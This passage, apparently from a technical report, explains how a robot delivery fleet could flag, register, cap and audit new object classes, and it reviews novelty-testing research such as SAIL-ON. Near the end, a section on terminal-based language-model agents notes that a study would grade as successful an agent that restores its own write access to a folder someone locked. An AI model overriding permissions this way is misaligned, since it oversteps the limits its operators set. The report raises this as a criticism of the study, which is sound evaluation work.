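Suppose the gambler is betting against the claim that each event in one kind of scene has at most a 1% chance of being flagged, whatever happened before. Before each event, the gambler bets a tenth of their current wealth that it will be flagged, and a winning bet returns 100 times the stake. A flag therefore multiplies the gambler's wealth by 10.9, and an event without a flag multiplies it by 0.9. Three flags in a row raise it from 1 to 1,295. If the company registers a class when the wealth reaches 1,000, the chance of ever registering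 a false class across 50 kinds of scene is at most 5%.

Three flags can be enough here because events that raise no flag also affect the bet. An ordinary kind of scene has 280 events a week, and the 277 or so without a flag reduce the wealth. But the system has to identify which unflagged events belong with the flagged ones. If it counts sheep together with 280 dogs, a few extra flags will be hard to detect.

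The 1% rate at which known events pass the threshold must also hold for every kind of scene in all weather. If snow raises it to 30%, the wealth typically passes 1,000 after about 11 events, which takes less than seven hours. By evening, most of the 50 kinds of scene would have a false class. Ziyu Xu and Aaditya Ramdas used e-values to build an online rule whose false discovery rate guarantee holds however the tests depend on one another. Their rule would not help in the snow, because the bets would no longer be fair.

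### Limiting what a false class can do

The company can instead assume that any class may be false and limit the harm. Suppose it allows at most three provisional classes at a time and lets each add at most 20 units of loss a day, the equivalent of five stops. Once a class reaches its limit, the robots act for the rest of the day as if nobody had registered it. False classes can then add at most 60 units a day, even if every registration is false and an attacker controls what the robots see.

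This is the only one of these controls that gives a guarantee without statistical assumptions. Counting flags, dividing an error budget and betting with e-values all depend on assumptions about how false flags arise. The cap depends only on design and bookkeeping, which engineers can check:

- A provisional class may make robots more cautious but never less. A class that let them edge past an animal could cost 500 units in a single accident.
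- The system has to know the most a stop could cost before ordering it. In a crosswalk a stop costs 50 units, more than a class's daily allowance, so a provisional class may not order one there.
- Only stops that the detector would not have ordered anyway count toward the limit.

Review needs its own limit, because 15 extra stops a day would take almost four hours of a reviewer's time.

The cap does the most harm when several new classes arrive together. Suppose a summer festival brings food carts, pony rides and street sweepers to the sidewalks in the week the city licenses rental scooters. If the first three take all the places, scooters can't be registered until a place opens, which could take the full 90 days until a provisional class expires. The detector misses four of the day's 20 scooters, so the loss during that time could be 2,000 units a day, more than thirty times what the cap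 allows.

False classes can cause the same problem. If the system registers a class automatically after three flags, false classes would typically fill all three places in two or three days, and an attacker could fill them sooner by staging three odd scenes a few times each. Losses would stay within the limit, but the system could no longer learn anything new. The company therefore still needs a strict rule for registration, and it should reserve one place for classes that a person nominates.

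It can also change the cap without giving up the guarantee. The 60-unit limit depends only on the total allowance, so six classes could share it at 10 units each. Or a manager could allow six classes at the full 20 units for the two weeks of the festival. False classes could then add at most 120 units a day, still far less than the cost of leaving out the scooters.

### Expiry, merging and rollback

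A system should eventually remove false classes. *Distributed dual vigilance fuzzy adaptive resonance theory learns online, retrieves arbitrarily-shaped clusters* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019) describes topoART, an algorithm that treats new categories as candidates. At regular intervals, it removes candidates that have been assigned too few events and makes the rest permanent.

Other algorithms also remove weak categories. The algorithm in *Towards Initialization-Agnostic Clustering with Iterative Adaptive Resonance Theory* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes through the stored data repeatedly. On each pass, it deletes every category that has lost members since the previous pass and lowers the vigilance of the rest by 1%. Qu, Li and colleagues designed it to make the results less sensitive to a poor initial vigilance, and tested it on 15 datasets. *PHIDA* (2026) removes certain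 isolated clusters while it learns from a stream.

All these rules can delete real but rare classes. If a class needed 20 events in 90 days to be kept, the livestock class would fail with about 13 flocks, and a class for an annual parade would fail every year. The company should archive an expired class instead of erasing it. Archiving frees a place for another class, and if the event returns, a reviewer can restore the old class with its original video and evidence.

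Merging can remove duplicate classes. Brito da Silva and colleagues add a second stage, Merge ART, that combines categories the first stage separated only because of the order in which events arrived. On 30 benchmark datasets presented in random order, the two stages together did better than the best other ART-based systems. The fleet should also check whether two classes need the same response. Sheep and goats probably do, even if they look different on camera.

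When engineers are unsure whether a class is real, archiving it is safer than merging it with another. If they archive livestock, the robots go back to flagging four flocks out of five, so they misread one every five weeks, an average loss of about 14 units a day. If they merge livestock with dogs, the detector treats sheep as familiar and stops flagging them, so the robots misread a flock every week and the average loss is about 71 units a day.

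Rollback also has to restore the known classes. The easiest way is to copy events into a provisional class instead of moving them, so the pale dogs still count as dogs until someone confirms the new class. Engineers also need to keep the earlier version of the classifier and its thresholds. They can test the procedure by registering a dummy class, deleting it and rerunning a saved day of events, which should produce the same decisions as before.

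## Testing the whole procedure on events its designers did not foresee

If the delivery company tests its procedure by showing the robots something new, any event its own engineers choose is one they have foreseen. Engineers who think of leading a llama down the sidewalk have already thought about large animals, and they probably had such animals in mind when they chose the sensors and the conservative default. If the robots handle the llama well, that is only weak evidence that they would handle a sinkhole well.

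### Where surprising events can come from

Holding out a known class is the method that takes the least work. For example, engineers remove strollers from the training data and then present them as new. They could do this with each of the fleet's 40 classes in turn, and they would know the right answer every time. But strollers would not be entirely new to the system, because the engineers mounted the camera where strollers would be in view, and the internet images used to pretrain a network probably included thousands of strollers.

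The company can instead ask an independent team to invent the events and keep them secret. That team may imagine much the same events as the company's own staff would, but nobody can adjust the system to fit a list they haven't seen.

Engineers can test software on real surprises, rather than ones they imagine, by replaying a recording of an event that confused a system. They use a version of the software frozen before the event, because later versions may have been designed with it in mind. For example, Uber's newer software braked in time in a simulation of the Tempe crash, but its engineers already knew about the crash, so the simulation tested a repair rather than the handling of a surprise. Replays are also limited because the recorded scene can't change in response to the software. If a robot stopped in front of a flock, but the software being tested would have crept forward, the recording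 can't show whether the flock would have bolted.

Incident data from deployment come from real events and real reviewers, but they include only the surprises that somebody noticed. With the loose detector, about 1,978 events a day go unflagged, and about 0.48 of them are new. Reviewers would have to check about 41,000 randomly chosen unflagged events to find ten new ones, which would take 114 hours at ten seconds each. A company could do this once a year to estimate directly how many real new events its detector misses.

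### How SAIL-ON kept the new events secret

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency ran SAIL-ON, a research program on "open-world novelty", from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Ten teams built agents, six independent teams built the tests, and a firewall separated the two groups. The test teams altered games such as Monopoly, Angry Birds and Minecraft, as well as image and activity recognition tasks. They sorted their changes into eight types, from new objects to new goals. In chess, for instance, captured pieces might return to the board after a delay.

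Each trial began with ordinary games. The testers then changed something, without telling the agent when, and left the change in place. For comparison, a baseline agent that could not adapt played the same series.

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the Monopoly version, which had 45 to 50 secret changes. In one example, Boardwalk, one of two blue properties, turns lime green. Players must normally own every property of a color before they can build on it, so whoever buys Boardwalk, now the only lime green property, could build immediately. If both blue properties turned lime green, play would hardly change, and an agent could safely ignore the new color. Testers therefore have to check that a change calls for a different response, which is also the test for whether sheep need their own class.

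The firewall was not perfect. Agent teams had a public set of sample changes, and the testers sometimes released changes they had used. Kejriwal and Thomas acknowledge that they trusted the teams not to exploit technical cues in the software. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, who describe their own agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), write that the teams also knew each trial would contain one lasting change. A delivery robot would not be told this in advance. Holder and colleagues add that the secrecy makes it hard for peer reviewers to verify results.

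### Measures for the whole chain

SAIL-ON supplies the first four measures below. The fleet also needs the last three.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Events between the change and the agent's signal | Leaves out trials in which the agent never detected the change |
| Early false alarms | Share of trials with a signal before the change | Any system that flags often fails nearly every trial |
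| Performance kept | Agent's performance after the change / baseline's before it | Can exceed 1 because the agent was better to begin with |
| Advantage over baseline | Agent's performance after / (agent's after + baseline's after) | Winning 6% against 2% scores 0.75, the same as 60% against 20% |
| Correct registrations | Share of new classes that get exactly one class of their own | Hides damage to the old classes |
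| False registrations | Share of registered classes that are false | Looks perfect if the system never registers anything |
| Harm while waiting | Total loss from the first new event until the system handles the class correctly | Depends on rough cost figures |

Holder and colleagues also calculate performance separately for the first and last 10% of events after the change, which distinguishes the initial loss from the later recovery.

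The fleet can't apply the false-alarm measure to individual flags. A detector that flags 1% of known events has a 37% chance of flagging none of 100 such events, and almost no chance of going a day without a flag. The measure makes more sense for registrations, which the fleet uses to declare that something has changed.

Measuring only detection delay also leaves out much of the harm. A fleet that registers rental scooters after ten similar flags raises its first flag as soon as one that registers them after three, but it loses nearly 900 more units before it can handle the scooters correctly.

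A score should also give credit for stopping when that is the right choice. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a SAIL-ON scenario in which an agent gets 1 for completing its mission, 0.5 for aborting it after correctly detecting something new, and 0 for failing, for instance by running out of time. The half point is arbitrary. Given the fleet's losses of 4 units for a stop and 500 for a misreading, a justified stop should score about 0.99.

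### Playing well without noticing the change

Independent evaluators tested Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' Monopoly agent against three simple programmed opponents in trials of 100 games each. The table shows some of the results.

| Change to the game | Trials with correct detection | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| Medium change to an attribute, such as rents | 90% | 94% |
| Hard change to the layout or color sets | 32% | 82% |
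| Hard new class of object or action | 48% | 29% |

The agent detected the hard new classes more often than the hard layout changes, but it played far worse with the new classes. It probably coped with the new layouts because it calculates the value of a position from the current board, so it can adjust without detecting a change. That calculation may not account for a new kind of object. The 94% result shows that a change can also make a game easier, so testers need a baseline that plays the changed game too.

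Holder and colleagues concluded something similar from the whole program. Performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection, and working out what kind of change had occurred did not help agents much in adapting to it. This is a reason to build a good default before improving the detector. The argument is weaker for the fleet's cameras, because a robot that mistakes a sheep for a dog may get no feedback until it hits the sheep, whereas an agent playing Monopoly can see its money running out. Holder and colleagues note that in perception tasks the feedback has to come from outside, for example as labels for new images.

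*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) compared programs with people in Angry Birds, a game about launching birds at targets. The tasks applied eight changes to five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, and were designed so that the usual shot would fail. People did far better than the 11 programs and adapted faster. A program can detect the change in these tasks by trying the usual shot and missing, so a fair test of detection needs separate trials.

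*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) instead tests strategies that never adapt, in tournaments held before and after a change to the game. How well they performed after the change varied greatly with the kind of change. A test of the fleet should also measure performance without adaptation, because the robots run the old software until somebody registers a new class. But all the tests described here used games with clear scores, in which mistakes have no consequences outside the game.

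### A robot that meets an orange

Su (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects*, tested the step from detecting an unknown kind of object to registering it as a new class. A simulated robot that knew apples, bananas and cups encountered oranges. Three methods each detected 99.7% of the unknown samples. One could only detect, so it never formed a new class. Another decided at random whether to add one, and formed the correct class at a rate of 0.167 and false classes at a rate of 0.367. Su's own method first checked whether the unknown samples formed a stable group that no existing class explained. It formed the correct class every time and no false ones.

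The identical detection rates show that a detector's score cannot predict how registration will go. But the comparison is weak evidence for Su's method, because one rival could not add a class and the other was guessing. The test was also very small, with 30 simulated rounds, three known classes and the same new fruit each time. Even for oranges, 30 successes in 30 rounds are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%.

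In another of Su's simulations, a robot had to learn a short way to set a washing machine to quick wash. Su's method and ordinary trial and error both arrived at a four-step routine that always worked, but 29% of the trial-and-error attempts failed during learning. A test that scored only the final routine would give both methods the same score and miss these failures, which don't matter much with a washing machine but might with a flock of sheep.

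### Registering classes without a reviewer

Bhavaraju, Basiri and Nicholson (2026), in *General Supervised Learning Framework for Open World Classification*, automate the whole path from flag to new class. Their framework starts from a classifier's list of probabilities for an event, P, and compares it with the average list for each known class, Q:

distance(P, Q) = √[½ × D(P, M) + ½ × D(Q, M)]

M is the average of P and Q, and D(P, M) is the sum of P(k) × log[P(k)/M(k)] over all known classes k. The framework flags an event if its distance from every known class is more than 3.16 standard deviations above that class's average distance. In any distribution, at most 10% of values lie that far from the mean.

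The framework then records the highest-ranked known classes for each flagged event, usually about half of all known classes. For a sheep, this "residual signature" might be dog and stroller. If more than 10% of the flagged events share the most common signature, those events become a new class. The framework retrains the classifier with the new class and repeats the process.

| Data | Known classes | New classes | Share of events that were new | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
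|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover | 5 | 1 | 46% | 51% | 90% |
| Activity sensors | 4 | 2 | 74% | 24% | 93% |
| Handwritten digits | 7 | 3 | 50% | 48% | 75% |
| Disaster tweets | 3 | 1 | 69% | 24% | 77% |

The improvements are large partly because so many of the events were new, and a classifier with no class for new events gets all of them wrong. On the tweets, accuracy for the known classes fell from 78% to 64%. Bhavaraju and colleagues do not consider this drop substantial, although their guidelines advise checking that known classes lose no more than 10% in accuracy. If new tweets had been as rare as the fleet's new events, overall accuracy would have fallen by about 13 points instead of rising by 53.

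They also ran the detector on programmers' messages that all came from five known classes. It flagged 52 of 1,351 messages, and they conclude that the framework would stop there because no group would be large enough to register. That conclusion seems wrong. Five classes make only ten possible pairs, so at least one pair must cover six or more of the 52 messages. This is over the 10% minimum, so the framework as written would register a false class.

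In the tweet test, Bhavaraju and colleagues also checked what share of all events the framework had flagged, and went ahead only because it was more than 10%. That check would prevent the false class, but it would also block every real class, because the fleet flags only about 1% of its events.

The framework has other weaknesses, most of which Bhavaraju and colleagues report themselves. With only two known digits, it merged two new ones into a single class. When the signatures were too short, it split two digits into three classes. With a classifier that was right 70% of the time, it flagged nothing. It also needs its data in batches, and they have not compared it with other methods.

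### Language-model agents whose usual method stops working

In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (September 2026), Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues tested agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Their software starts with a task that an agent has completed and looks for something the agent assumed, such as having permission to write to a folder. It then makes that assumption false, for example by making the folder read-only, without changing the instructions or the grading. It keeps the altered task only if the old solution fails, an adapted one works, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can solve it at least once. This method depends less on imagination because the assumptions come from what agents did.

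The researchers gave seven models 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from three collections. Average success fell from 84% on the original tasks to 53% on the altered ones in the first collection, from 64% to 38% in the second, and from 56% to 40% in the third. The table shows the results for four of the models on the first collection.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
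| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but did much worse on the altered ones, so ordinary test results are a poor guide to how well an agent adapts.

Most of the difference arose after the agents noticed something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized the change in about 80% of their attempts, but GPT-5.5 then revised its approach in 78% of all attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. Weaker models more often repeated the command that had just failed. When the instructions described the change, the models recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance. The fleet's operator could run a similar test by telling some robots in advance that scooters have arrived. If those robots still handle scooters badly, a better detector will not solve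 the problem.

Singh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B. Ordinary training raised its success rate on altered tasks from 7% to only 11%. When altered tasks replaced half of the training set, that rate reached 28% to 30%, and the success rate on the original tasks changed little.

The tests are artificial. Each task has only one change, and GPT-5.5 helped to write, filter and judge the tasks, which may favor it. Every task is solvable, so an agent never does best by stopping to ask. In the read-only example, the researchers would accept an agent that restored its own write access, but on a company's computer, someone may have locked the folder for a reason. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that completing a task can involve harmful actions or broken rules, but their success rates don't measure this.

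### Staging events for the whole chain

None of these studies tested an agent together with the reviewers who would answer its flags, so they leave out reviewer error and waiting times. The delivery company could include both by asking an outside team to stage harmless events from a sealed list on ordinary routes. The engineers and reviewers should not know the dates, and some weeks should pass without a staged event, because people who expect something new look harder. With 40 different events, a measured catch rate of 80% would be accurate to within about 12 percentage points. Dangerous events would still have to be tested in simulation.

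### A checklist for auditors

An auditor of a deployed system can ask for the following.

| Records to ask for | Numbers that should exist | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Dated list of classes and software versions | First-time classes per week, next to the forecast | "We have covered every case" |
| Every test event, with who chose it and when | Number of different new kinds tested, and the share caught | The people who set the threshold also chose the events |
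| All flags, plus a random sample of unflagged events | False flags by weather and place; missed new events per 10,000 | Nobody looks at unflagged events |
| What the system did after each flag | Longest wait; harm per flag | "It stops, so it is safe" |
| Review queue and reviewers' answers | Waits on the worst day; miss rate on planted cases | Only an average wait or overall accuracy |
| Register of provisional classes | Time from first event to registration; shares confirmed, merged and deleted | The company has never deleted a class |
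| Tests before and after each registration | Accuracy on old classes and on new ones, separately | A single accuracy figure for everything |
| Follow-up on each repair | Similar events since the repair | Engineers tested the repair only on the recording that prompted it |

The auditor should also pick one past event that the designers did not foresee and trace it through these records, from the first observation to the latest follow-up, noting when each step happened. If the company picked the event, it would probably choose one that went well. The logs need to show which class the software assigned to the event at the time, or the company cannot know which part to repair.
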